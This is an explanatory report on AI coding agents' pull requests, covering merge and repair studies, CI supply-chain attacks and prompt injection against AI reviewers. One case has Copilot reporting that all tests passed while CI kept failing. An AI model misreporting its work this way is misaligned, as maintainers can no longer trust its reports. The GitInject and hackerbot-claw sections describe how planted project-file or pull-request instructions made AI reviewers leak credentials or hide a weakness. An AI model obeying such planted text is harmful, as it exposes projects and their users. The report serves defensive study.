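The AIDev dataset began in 2025 with the 456,000 agentic pull requests analysed in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a larger version with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, all by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Most studies use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with over 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), because it includes comments, reviews and commits.

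The AIDev dataset identifies agent pull requests by the traces agents leave. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) lists these as bot accounts, labels that agent platforms add, and signs of non-human authorship in commits. The dataset therefore misses agent use that leaves no such traces. It also includes 6,618 human pull requests for comparison, but *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) notes that it provides only their task type and repository details. Researchers who want a proper human baseline have to collect the remaining data themselves.

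Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests in the curated subset and Claude Code only 1.4%, so an average over the subset mostly describes Codex. More than 96% of the full dataset comes from repositories outside the subset, many of them small or personal. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) prefers the subset because it leaves out abandoned and single-author repositories. But the subset is selected by stars, which measure popularity, and one person may still do nearly all the merging in a popular project.

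Many developers also merge their own agents' work. For *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) collected a separate set of pull requests from four of the agents in much the same way. In 6,337 of 6,819 merged pull requests (93%), the person who gave the agent the task also merged the result. The researchers had excluded people who used agents in several repositories, so the share may differ elsewhere. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that AIDev does not record whether a person invoked the agent or it acted autonomously. A merge in these data therefore often means that a developer accepted work they had requested, which is a weaker endorsement than a maintainer accepting a stranger's work.

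Most of the data also end by August 2025, before the current models were released. A newer version of AIDev runs to March 2026, but Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, found that the lists of changed files were missing for 66% of that month's pull requests. They analyzed data from June and July 2025 instead.

### Failed checks and merging

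Agentic pull requests with more failed checks are less likely to be merged. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, counted the failed checks on the last commit of each pull request in the curated subset. Maintainers merged 71.5% of these pull requests. Most of the merged ones had few or no failed checks, while many of the unmerged ones had several.

In a statistical model that accounted for the size of the change and the amount of review, each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. If a pull request with no failed checks has a 75% chance of being merged, an otherwise similar one has a 72% chance with one failed check and a 58% chance with five.

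The researchers also report Cliff's delta, an effect size that compares randomly chosen pairs of one merged and one unmerged pull request. The share of pairs in which the unmerged pull request had more failed checks was 24 percentage points higher than the share in which the merged one did. Ehsani and colleagues call this a moderate effect, though it is small by commonly used thresholds. It was still larger than the effects for lines changed (17 points) and files changed (10 points).

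A count of failures does not distinguish a pull request that passed twenty checks from one on which no checks ran. The model also leaves out the project, the agent and the type of task, all of which could affect both check results and merging. For example, documentation changes rarely break tests, and maintainers merged 84% of them but only 55% of performance changes.

Cynthia and colleagues separated passing checks from missing ones. They scored developers by the share of a project's pull requests they had written or reviewed, and called roughly the top fifth core developers and the rest peripheral. The comparison covers only people who merged the work they had given to an agent, so the peripheral developers are not outsiders.

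| State of the checks at merging | Core developers (1,018 merges) | Peripheral developers (5,319 merges) |
|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Failed | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| None ran | 11.2% | 19.1% |
| Not accounted for | 21.1% | 17.8% |

The last row is the remainder after adding up the published percentages, and it may consist of checks that GitHub reported as skipped or cancelled. Peripheral developers merged without any checks 7.9 percentage points more often, and with failing checks 3.5 points more often. A few heavy users may account for part of these differences, because the median peripheral developer had two agentic pull requests while the average was six. The similarity between the groups matters more for the value of a check, because only about half of the merges in each had a full set of successful checks.

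In one case, a peripheral developer asked Copilot to convert a set of interface tests. When CI failed, Copilot made another change and reported that all tests were passing, but CI failed again. After several more rounds, the developer merged the change with two checks still failing. This may have been reasonable, since some checks fail for unrelated reasons, but the record does not show why the developer ignored them.

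### Why the link does not show that passing code is good

Many projects set GitHub to block a merge until certain checks pass, so every merged change would have passed them even if the check results were random. Where the maintainer can choose whether to merge, they usually see the check results first, so the decision isn't an independent judgement of the code. METR's reviewers, by contrast, did not see CI results, and they rejected about 60% of the patches that had passed.

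The intention to merge can also affect check results. A developer who plans to merge a change has a reason to fix its failed checks first, while failures in an abandoned pull request stay unfixed. Ehsani and colleagues looked at the last commit, so in this case their data would show a link between check results and merging even if no maintainer had looked at a check.

A merge also doesn't prove that the code is good. Once merged, the volunteer's faulty weather fix would count as another change that passed its checks and was merged.

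### Reasons for rejection

Rejection is a poor guide to whether code is bad. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. Only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% showed no evidence of a reason.

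Agent failures make up 53% of the explained cases and at least 35.7% of all cases. If every unexplained case were also an agent failure, the share of all cases would be 69%.

In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues read 109 rejected pull requests from each of the five agents and 109 from people, and found no stated reason for rejection in 67.9% of the 654. This share is higher than Peralta and colleagues', probably because Nakashima and colleagues relied on the review discussion, whereas Peralta and colleagues also accepted a failing check as a reason and left out pull requests that no person had commented on.

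Rejections without a stated reason were nearly as common for people's pull requests (62.4%) as for agents' (69.0%), so they mostly reflect how projects close pull requests in general. In some of these cases, the contributor had opened and closed the pull request on the same day. Only one rejection cited distrust of AI-written code, though a maintainer who considers a submission worthless may not bother to comment.

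Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests and attributed 17% of the rejections to failing builds or tests. Reviewers had called the code incorrect or incomplete in another 6%. Larger shares had received no meaningful human response (38%) or duplicated another pull request (24%).

In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) studied 306 rejected bug fixes from every agent except Codex. They attributed 7% of the rejections to failed checks, 17% to automatic closure after inactivity, and 8% to the agent breaking down or becoming unreachable. They found no clear reason for 49%. The two people who classified the cases initially disagreed on 93 of the 306, so the smaller percentages are rough.

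The 6% probably understates how much of the rejected code was wrong, because a maintainer who sees a failing build may not look for other faults. But rejected pull requests also include duplicates and abandoned experiments, and a duplicate can be good code that passes every test. Using rejected pull requests to estimate how often bad changes pass tests would count these as bad changes.

### Merges without outside review

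When nobody reviews a change, its checks may be the only evidence about it. Soualhi and Suleiman counted a merge as unreviewed if nobody except the author had commented on or reviewed the pull request. By this measure, 79% of merged agentic pull requests in AIDev and 49% in a second dataset, MOSAIC-3M, were unreviewed. Codex accounted for 90% of the unreviewed merges in AIDev.

The study focuses on pull requests that change both application code and deployment files, which control how a project builds, tests and releases its software. These made up about 4.5% of merged agentic pull requests. The researchers paired each one with a pull request by the same agent that changed only application code, in a similar kind of project and with a similar number of application files.

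| Merged pull requests | Unreviewed, application code only | Unreviewed, with deployment files |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |

The unreviewed agentic changes to both kinds of file were merged after a median of 26 minutes in AIDev and 31 minutes in MOSAIC-3M. The reviewed ones took a median of 50 hours in AIDev and 16 hours in MOSAIC-3M. The 56.2% figure is based on only 80 pairs, so it could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low, but the gap between agents and people in MOSAIC-3M is much larger than ten points.

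More than 70% of the changes to both kinds of file included CI or release files. Such a change can alter the workflow used to check it. As with edited tests, a passing result doesn't reveal whether the agent updated a command that the new code needs or removed a step that kept failing. Projects that otherwise trust their checks therefore have good reason to require human approval for changes to workflow files.

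Repository records may understate human attention, because a developer who reads every line of an agent's work before merging it leaves the same trace as one who reads none. Peralta and colleagues also found little visible review. Of 364 merged pull requests, 79% had neither a visible round of feedback and revision nor any commits by a reviewer. Reviewers took part in one of these ways in 59% of Copilot's merged pull requests but in only one of Codex's 167. This difference probably reflects how developers use the two products as much as the quality of the code.

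To check whether the gap simply reflects maintainers merging their own agents' work, Soualhi and Suleiman looked at 2,232 pull requests from accounts with no formal role in the project. Other people reviewed 82.7% of the human pull requests and 63.6% of the agentic ones. After adjustment for size, tests and the project's popularity, an agentic pull request had 64% lower odds of review. However, some agents submit from their own bot accounts. If the study classed those accounts as outsiders, some of the agentic pull requests could have come from maintainers' own agents, and the gap would be weaker evidence of how maintainers treat strangers' AI-written code.

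Soualhi and Suleiman do not report how many of the unreviewed merges had passed their checks. Many may not have, since people in Cynthia and colleagues' data often merged their own agents' work with checks failing or absent.

### Repairs after merging

A later fix is better evidence of a fault than a rejection, because somebody found something in the merged code that needed correcting. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for such fixes in AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. For each merged pull request, they searched the next 30 days for a merged bug fix that changed at least one of the same files, ignoring files that nearly every change touches, such as changelogs. They then used a language model to judge whether each candidate repaired the earlier change or only changed the same file. In a sample that one of the researchers checked, 90% of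 the repairs the model identified were real.

Of 4,505 agentic merges, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a verified one. In the period for which the researchers also had human data, the verified rates were 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agentic merges as for human ones (plausible range 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes within the 30 days came in the first week.

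The comparison adjusts for the repository but not for the kind or size of change. Some of the difference could exist because developers gave agents more of the tasks that tend to need fixing. A fix also requires somebody to notice the fault and repair it, and teams with agents may do this faster. The search missed repairs in other files and repairs that took longer than 30 days, so the true rates are probably higher for both groups.

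The agent that submitted the original change opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agentic merges, people opened 27.4% and other agents opened 3.0%. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to human merges. These figures don't show who discovered the faults, because a person may have noticed a crash and told the agent to repair it.

Within a repository, an agentic pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, after adjustment for the number of files. Repeated attempts may make a final pass less trustworthy, or hard tasks may need more attempts and also go wrong more often. We cannot distinguish between these explanations from this study.

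Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found no such disadvantage for agents in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* They compared 2,275 merged agentic pull requests with the same number of human ones from the same Python projects and periods. They searched for commits whose messages contained words such as "bug" or "fix", then traced the lines those commits changed back to whoever last edited them. If someone later replaced the weather program's "return 0" in a commit called "fix empty columns", this method would attribute the fault to the volunteer.

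In each of the four periods, agentic pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to contain a commit that the method identified as the source of a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and even then it was negligible. But the tracing is unreliable. In an earlier evaluation of the same tool, which the researchers cite, only 39% of the commits it identified had introduced a bug. If false positives are equally common among agentic and human commits, they bring the two rates closer together and can hide a real difference.

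The two results therefore conflict less than they appear to. The verified fixes counted by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues are the better measure, and by that measure agentic merges seem to need somewhat more repair, perhaps 13 more per 1,000 merges within a month. But the lower end of their range is close to no difference, and the data predate August 2025, so the gap could be quite different for current agents.

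None of these studies counts reverts, which undo an earlier merge. AIDev labels reverts separately from fixes, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched only pull requests labelled as fixes, so they would have missed most reverts. This could leave out some of the worst mistakes, since a maintainer who finds a serious fault may undo the whole change rather than repair it. Agents submitted only 16 pull requests labelled as reverts in the curated subset, but the published figures do not show whose work these undid.

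### The missing link between passes and later defects

None of these studies tests whether changes that passed their checks needed fewer repairs than changes that didn't. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merges by commits, review time, review activity and later edits to the pull request. Neither they nor Mazloomzadeh and colleagues separated merges by check result.

A study that did so would need a record of whether each check passed, failed or did not run on the exact version that maintainers merged. It would also need data on whether the pull request had changed the tests or the workflow, and on how many attempts had come before. The number of attempts is hard to recover because an agent's test runs on a developer's own machine leave no public record, and projects often combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it. Soualhi and Suleiman found that 69% of the AIDev merges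 they examined had only a single commit for this reason.

The researchers would then need to track verified fixes, reverts and repairs made outside pull requests for the same length of time after each merge. Comparing changes of similar size and type within one project would remove many other differences. Including people's pull requests would show whether passing checks are a less reliable signal when an agent wrote the code.

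Such a study would need about 1,900 merges with passing checks and 1,900 with failing checks to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 4% of the first group and 6% of the second later needed a fix. It would need more if many of the merges came from the same projects. Cynthia and colleagues' data contain only about 1,230 merges with failing checks.

Developers who merge a change despite a failed check have often decided that the failure doesn't matter, so those merges may be safer than a typical failing change. Changes that a project rejects never reach its users, so nobody learns what damage they would have done. Repository records could therefore show how often merged changes that had passed their checks later needed repair. To find out how often checks pass bad changes, researchers would also have to judge the rejected ones, as METR's maintainers did with patches that had failed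 their tests.

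## Reported attacks through automated checks

Studies of merges and repairs treat a check as a measurement of the code, and a project has to run the code to measure it. A hostile pull request can do its damage in the first seconds of a CI run, so the attacker may not care whether the tests pass or a maintainer merges the change.

### What a test run can reach

The submitter can put malicious commands in a test file, the build script, settings that the test tool loads before the first test, or a library that the change adds as a dependency.

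Hostile code can do little except waste computing time on a fresh virtual machine with nothing valuable on it. But if the weather project's workflow also uploads new releases, it loads the upload password, and a test could send that password to a stranger's server and then report a pass. GitHub also gives each run a token, a temporary password for acting on the repository. If the token has write permission, whoever holds it may be able to change the project's code directly.

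GitHub decides how much to trust a workflow run mainly by its trigger, the event that starts it. Two triggers with confusingly similar names respond to pull requests, and GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains how they differ when the pull request comes from a fork.

| | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file that runs | The pull request's version | The main code's version |
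| Code fetched by default | The proposed change, combined with the main code | The main code only |
| Token | Read-only | Can have write permission |
| Other secrets | Withheld | Available |
| Suitable for | Building and testing a stranger's change | Tasks that never run it, such as adding labels |

GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered by `pull_request` because a stranger controls everything that runs, including the workflow file. It can safely provide secrets to `pull_request_target` workflows because, by default, they run only the project's own code. They become dangerous when a maintainer adds steps that fetch and run the stranger's code, usually for an innocent reason, such as tests that need a library from a password-protected private server. Security researchers call this mistake a "pwn request", after slang for taking over a computer. Workflows triggered by comments can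 contain the same mistake.

GitHub has recently narrowed this route. In June, GitHub (2026) announced a change that makes its standard step for fetching code refuse a fork's code in such runs, though a workflow can still fetch the code by other means. GitHub later announced in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) that, from that date, it will block the trigger in all public repositories that have not explicitly allowed it.

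### The hackerbot-claw campaign, February 2026

On 20 February 2026, somebody created a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. Over the next ten days, the account looked for public repositories with weak workflows and opened pull requests to exploit them. By 1 March, Robinson was warning open-source projects about the campaign in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (2026).

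The fullest investigation is Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, published by StepSecurity, which sells security software for CI. It lists seven targets.

| Target | Weakness in the workflow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a directory of Go software | Ran the pull request's version of a quality-check script | Theft of a token with write permission |
| Trivy, a security scanner | Ran a set-up step from the pull request | Theft of a long-lived token, then takeover of the repository |
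| Akri, a cloud-computing project | Let anyone's comment start a script from the pull request | Attacker's code ran |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | Treated file names as part of a command | Attacker's code ran |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Treated the branch name as part of a command | Attacker's code probably ran |
| RustPython, a Python interpreter | Treated the branch name as part of a command | Command started but failed on an encoding error |
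| Ambient Code's platform | Gave an AI reviewer instructions from the pull request | Reviewer refused |

Sharma's report gives the number of successful attacks as four or more, five, and six in different places. Five seems the best count of targets where the attacker's main code ran. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* also gives five but includes RustPython, where only a fragment ran. The Microsoft case is the least certain of the five, because the main evidence is that a step which should take milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes.

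The attack on awesome-go took six pull requests over 18 hours. The first four failed for technical reasons, and the attacker adjusted the code each time, much as an honest agent revises a patch until it passes. In the last two, the hostile code ran before the real quality checks, and the final run sent the repository's token to the attacker. Both times the checks then completed normally and the step reported success, so a maintainer who looked only at that step's result would have seen nothing wrong.

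Trivy suffered the most damage. The hostile run began at 03:28 UTC on 28 February, and within 19 minutes the attacker was using a stolen token to change the repository directly, without a pull request. The attacker then made the repository private, put an empty one in its place, deleted years of releases and uploaded a suspicious extension for a popular code editor. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, replaced its passwords and tokens on 1 March but missed some (Aqua Security, 2026). The unsafe check therefore led to harmful software reaching users on 19 March, when an attacker used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. Aqua Security describes this as a later stage of the same attack, whereas Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) attributes it to a group called TeamPCP and treats the bot's campaign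 as a separate example.

Datadog, a software-monitoring company, published its own account, *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper. It reports that the attacker's command first ran 17 seconds after the first pull request opened, and failed. A second pull request succeeded 15 seconds after it opened. Datadog's automatic detector had flagged the first one within seconds, but no human reviewer could have read either change in time. The attacker added a harmless commit on a new branch, but other restrictions protected the main code, and the run had no access to critical secrets.

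It is unclear how autonomous the attacker was. The account worked through its targets quickly and published a description of its method, including an index of 47 vulnerability patterns. But the claim of autonomy came from the account itself, and a person may have steered it more closely than the profile suggested.

### The prt-scan campaign and later attacks

A less skilful attacker began exploiting the same trigger in March. *Six Accounts, One Actor*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, traces the campaign from 11 March to 3 April 2026 through six accounts that opened well over 500 malicious pull requests. Most came at the end, when the sixth account opened more than 475 in 26 hours. The attacker hid code in files that build and test tools run automatically, and gave the pull requests an unremarkable title about build settings.

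Wiz analysed more than 450 of the attempts and found that fewer than 10% succeeded. Most successful attacks were against small hobby projects, and they usually exposed only the run's temporary token, which soon expires. In worse cases, the attacker stole some credentials for Amazon's and Cloudflare's cloud services and compromised 106 versions of two JavaScript packages that shared a maintainer.

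Larger projects such as Sentry and NixOS blocked the attack by requiring approval for first-time contributors or by limiting who or what could start the workflow. Some attempts also failed because the attacker misunderstood GitHub's permissions, and two of the five stages of the hostile code needed write access that the stolen tokens usually lacked. Wiz infers that AI wrote much of the later code because the attacker tailored it to each project's programming language, though sometimes to the wrong one, as when a Python project received a Rust build file. The attack's speed is weaker evidence of AI, since an ordinary script can also open 18 pull requests an hour.

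The 10% figure applies only to repositories that the attacker picked because they used `pull_request_target`, not to all projects. Each attempt took the attacker very little effort, so even a low success rate produced dozens of victims.

Two later campaigns are known to have affected a smaller share of their targets. On 1 September, attackers posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments to 61 repositories, most of them within 43 minutes, with commands hidden in text that GitHub does not display. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) relays the security firm Radware's finding that the commands ran in two cases. In November, TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reported that attackers had used 4,837 stolen accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories. At least 1,835 of the repositories, or 3%, were affected.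 Stolen accounts make this kind of attack harder to stop, because a project that requires approval only for newcomers may not require it for a pull request from a known contributor's account.

### The XZ backdoor, 2024

The person or group behind the XZ backdoor had spent years earning the authority to publish releases, so they didn't need to steal an account or break into CI. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. An account named Jia Tan began sending patches to the project in 2021 and later became a co-maintainer.

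In February 2024 the account added two compressed files containing most of a hidden program to the project's test data. The additions looked ordinary because a compression tool has to be tested on odd and damaged files, and nobody can review a compressed file by reading it. Andres Freund, the engineer who exposed the backdoor, noted that no test in the first affected release used the two files.

A build script extracted the hidden program and inserted it into the XZ library. Jia Tan had put this script in the archives that Linux distributions download, but not in the public repository, and it acted only when packages were being built for certain Linux systems. On some of those systems, the remote login program loads the XZ library, so anyone with the attacker's private key could then have run commands on the machine. Automated tests of the repository could not have exposed the backdoor's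 behaviour, because the code there never activated it.

Jia Tan had also interfered with automated testing more directly. In 2023 the account got a feature turned off in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs with large numbers of unusual inputs. The backdoor later relied on that feature. After the first affected release, a memory-checking tool called Valgrind reported errors, and Jia Tan issued a second release intended to avoid them.

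Freund investigated because of those errors and because remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than before. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, before most stable Linux systems had adopted the affected versions. There is no sign that AI was involved. Withholding secrets from strangers' pull requests would not have prevented the attack, because the project had made Jia Tan a maintainer.

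### AI reviewers as a second way in

Many projects now use workflows where an AI model reviews pull requests or sorts incoming issues. The model has to read what strangers write, and the workflow may give it an access token and tools for running commands. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger puts instructions in that text, hoping the model will follow them. The pull request doesn't have to contain code that is harmful to run.

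*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines 1,033 AI-assisted building blocks for GitHub workflows and describes two forms of the problem. In one, the model carries out the attacker's instructions with its own tools. In the other, the attacker influences the model's answer, which a later script in the workflow uses as if it were safe. A project can therefore be exposed even if its AI model can only write text.

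Hackerbot-claw tried this too, by replacing the file in Ambient Code's repository that describes local conventions for the project's AI reviewer. The new version contained instructions to alter the project's front page, commit the change and post a false approval. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the attack and warned the maintainers. A second pull request presented similar instructions as ordinary review guidelines, and the model refused those as well. According to Sharma, the workflow also denied the model the tools it needed to edit files or commit changes, so the attack would probably have failed even if the model had followed the instructions. A false approval was still possible, because the model could post comments.

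Datadog's issue-sorting model, also a version of Claude, rejected two further attempts by the same account. These rejections are encouraging, but an attacker can keep trying. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models have since replaced both.

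Researchers have made such attacks work against several vendors' products. In April 2026, Aonan Guan's *Comment and Control* disclosed ways to steal credentials through Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot agent. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the malicious instructions arrived in pull request titles, issue text and hidden comments. Levi's *GitLost* describes how a public issue made GitHub's Agentic Workflows reveal data from the same organization's private repositories. Neither demonstration is evidence of how often criminals succeed.

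### The GitInject experiments

Isbarov and colleagues tested prompt injection on GitHub itself instead of in a simulation. For each run, their program created a temporary repository, installed an AI workflow, submitted the hostile text and checked what the workflow did. They tried eleven attacks on workflows built around Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline, an independent coding agent. Each of the four was vulnerable to at least one attack the researchers rated high severity.

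The result depended heavily on where the instructions appeared. The model receives text in a pull request's description as something to review. But the tools also look for a project instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, and treat its contents as instructions from the project's owner. When CI fetches the proposed change, it can also fetch the submitter's version of that file. The table shows how many attacks worked on each model. The number attempted varies because some attacks did not apply to every tool.

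| Model | Instructions in pull request or issue text | Instructions in the project file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

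One of the two project-file attacks made the AI reviewer reveal a credential. The other, which matters more for the value of a check, hid a fault from the reviewer. The pull request added a security function with a subtle weakness, along with project instructions that put this type of weakness outside the review's scope. Claude reported the weakness without the instructions but raised only other issues with them. A maintainer who relied on the review would have received a false pass, and the run would have shown no sign of a break-in.

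Two differences may explain why the reviewer in Ambient Code's repository refused its instructions while Sonnet 4.5 failed in the GitInject experiments. Hackerbot-claw asked for obviously improper actions, whereas the GitInject reviewer only had to leave something out, as a real project's guidelines might require. The Ambient Code reviewer also used a newer model, Sonnet 4.6. However, newer models did not always resist. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the set, followed both project files.

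The researchers ran each attack five times, and on GitHub all five runs of each attack gave the same result. With only five runs, though, the true success rate could be as low as 57% for attacks that always worked and as high as 43% for attacks that always failed. The two project-file attacks each worked on Sonnet 4.5 in all ten rewordings, so it is unlikely that the results depended on a lucky phrase. The same two attacks also worked with Claude Code on GitLab and Hugging Face, which also host code.

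Isbarov and colleagues considered only workflows that start without a maintainer's approval. They also changed the Gemini workflow's trigger from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target`, because otherwise a pull request from a fork could not have accessed the key that Gemini needs. Theft of that key is therefore a risk only for projects that have made the same choice, though these may be common, since `pull_request_target` is the obvious trigger for anyone who wants AI reviews of outsiders' changes. An attacker who only wants to hide a fault from the reviewer does not need to steal a secret.

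Platform details can also block an attack that seems sure to work. In one test, an AI agent that repaired failed CI runs obeyed instructions planted in an error message and moved a published release's label to unreviewed code in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's fork, the workflow never started because GitHub omits a piece of information that the workflow was waiting for. The researchers dropped this attack from their results. Conversely, three existing simulated benchmarks predicted that at least ten of 14 attacks that worked on GitHub would fail.

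The researchers reported the flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and waited an agreed period before releasing the attacks. They warn that the vendors may have changed their products in response, so some of the attacks may no longer work. They do not expect that fixing individual flaws will end the problem, because an instruction file is useful only if the model follows it, and vendors keep adding new kinds of files that the tools load.

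### How common such attacks are

Nobody knows how many pull requests attack the CI that tests them. Investigators start from an attack that somebody noticed, and the attackers in the best-known cases made themselves easy to notice. Hackerbot-claw used its own name and a lobster emoji. The prt-scan attacker gave every branch the same prefix, which helped Wiz connect the attacker's six accounts. Even so, three weeks passed before anyone reported the campaign publicly. Someone who sent a single hostile pull request with an ordinary name would be much harder to find.

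Attacks could look more successful than they are if failed attempts go unreported. When a project requires approval before a newcomer's checks run, a maintainer may close the pull request as spam without recognizing the attack, and the hostile code never runs. Successful attacks can also go unreported, which would have the opposite effect. An attacker who steals a token can delete evidence, and the Trivy repository's run history disappeared after the takeover. Surviving logs may show that a command ran but not what data it took. Radware could not tell whether the attackers in its two cases had changed any code.

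Counts also vary with what each investigator could see. Sharma found seven targets of hackerbot-claw, while Hamsen and colleagues, working from the account's activity log, counted 16 pull requests and two issues across nine repositories. For the busiest prt-scan account, SafeDep's *prt-scan* reports at least 256 pull requests on 3 April, while Wiz's total is more than 475 over two days. Most of the investigators sell security products and benefit from publicity about attacks, which is a reason to be cautious about claims such as StepSecurity's that its product could have prevented or detected every attack in the February campaign. It is less of a reason to doubt the incidents, several of which the victims confirmed.

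The number of exposed projects is just as uncertain. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 public workflow files that mention Claude Code's GitHub tool, 2,200 that mention Codex's and 1,600 that mention Gemini's. Some run only for maintainers, and others can't reach anything valuable. GitHub could estimate this better than outside researchers because, before enforcing its new default, it recorded which `pull_request_target` runs the rule would block. It could publish how many public projects still depended on the trigger, but somebody would still have to check which of those workflows ran a stranger's code to find out how many were vulnerable.

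## Restricted permissions and what they prevent and cost

A project can limit the damage from a hostile pull request without recognizing it as hostile. It can give each person, program and automated step only the access its task needs, a principle security engineers call least privilege. The weather program's tests need to read the proposed code and report a result, but they don't need the password for uploading releases. If the machine running them doesn't hold that password, a test written to steal it can't get it, and an honest agent that runs the wrong command can't publish a release.

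### Tokens and secrets

A workflow file can state, for each kind of access, whether its token may read, write or do neither. According to GitHub (2021), read access to the code is enough for a workflow that only copies and builds the project. If awesome-go's token had been limited in this way, the attacker who stole it could have done little more than read a public repository, which anyone can do. If the repository had been private, the attacker could still have read its code.

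These settings are coarse because GitHub applies them to a whole workflow or to a job, which is a group of steps that run together. *Granite* (2025) gives the example of a job that can write to pull requests, which means that a step that only lists the changed files can write to them too. An attacker who took over the listing tool could use it to approve a pull request, and somebody did compromise that tool in March 2025. Maintainers can reduce the problem by moving the steps that need more access into a separate job.

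The limits on `pull_request` runs from public forks apply regardless of the project's settings, so they protect even maintainers who have never thought about permissions. But they don't cover agents that work inside the repository. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, the security researcher adnanthekhan explains that GitHub's Copilot agent pushes its work to a branch in the project's own repository, where workflows can have secrets and a token with write access. GitHub had been stricter with Dependabot, its older tool for updating dependencies, whose runs get a separate set of secrets and a read-only token that can't approve pull requests. For Copilot, it relied on a person to approve each run.

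GitHub created `pull_request_target` because the limits on forks made chores such as labelling difficult (GitHub, 2021). The trigger's danger is easy to miss because the unsafe version of a workflow differs from the safe one by only one line (Fiedler and Larson, 2026, *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*).

### Approval before the checks run

Since April 2021, GitHub has required someone with write access to approve the checks on a first-time contributor's pull request before they start (GitHub, 2021). This gives a maintainer a chance to notice a strange build script before it runs. Refusing approval would have prevented every attack that Isbarov and colleagues studied, but the contributor would not have received the automated review. Once a maintainer approves the checks, the full risk of those attacks returns.

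The rule is weaker against a patient attacker, who can stop counting as a newcomer by first getting a spelling correction merged. It also doesn't cover `pull_request_target` runs, where it matters most. These runs start without manual approval (The Hacker News, 2026), so a project that uses this trigger has to build an approval step into the workflow itself.

Approval also offers less protection when what runs differs from what the person reviewed. In 2025 adnanthekhan found that an attacker could post an ordinary feature request, wait for a maintainer to assign it to Copilot, and change the text in the seconds before Copilot read it. Copilot could then write a dangerous workflow. GitHub required approval for runs that Copilot started, but an outsider could start this workflow without that approval by opening a pull request. GitHub fixed the trigger within days and the timing flaw by July.

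Since July 2026, GitHub has also held workflow runs that it identifies as potentially malicious in public repositories until a person with write access approves them from a logged-in web session (GitHub, 2026). This step is aimed at attackers who use stolen credentials to add workflows, and it works only when GitHub recognizes the run as suspicious.

### Isolated machines and separate publishing

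A fresh virtual machine disappears after the run, along with anything hostile code changed on it. If a project reuses its own computer for CI, one pull request's tests can leave behind a program that interferes with the next run. Even on a fresh machine, hostile code can still steal data during the run, because tests often need the internet to download libraries and hostile code can use the same connection. GitHub has a network firewall in preview, but so far it only logs outgoing traffic, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026).

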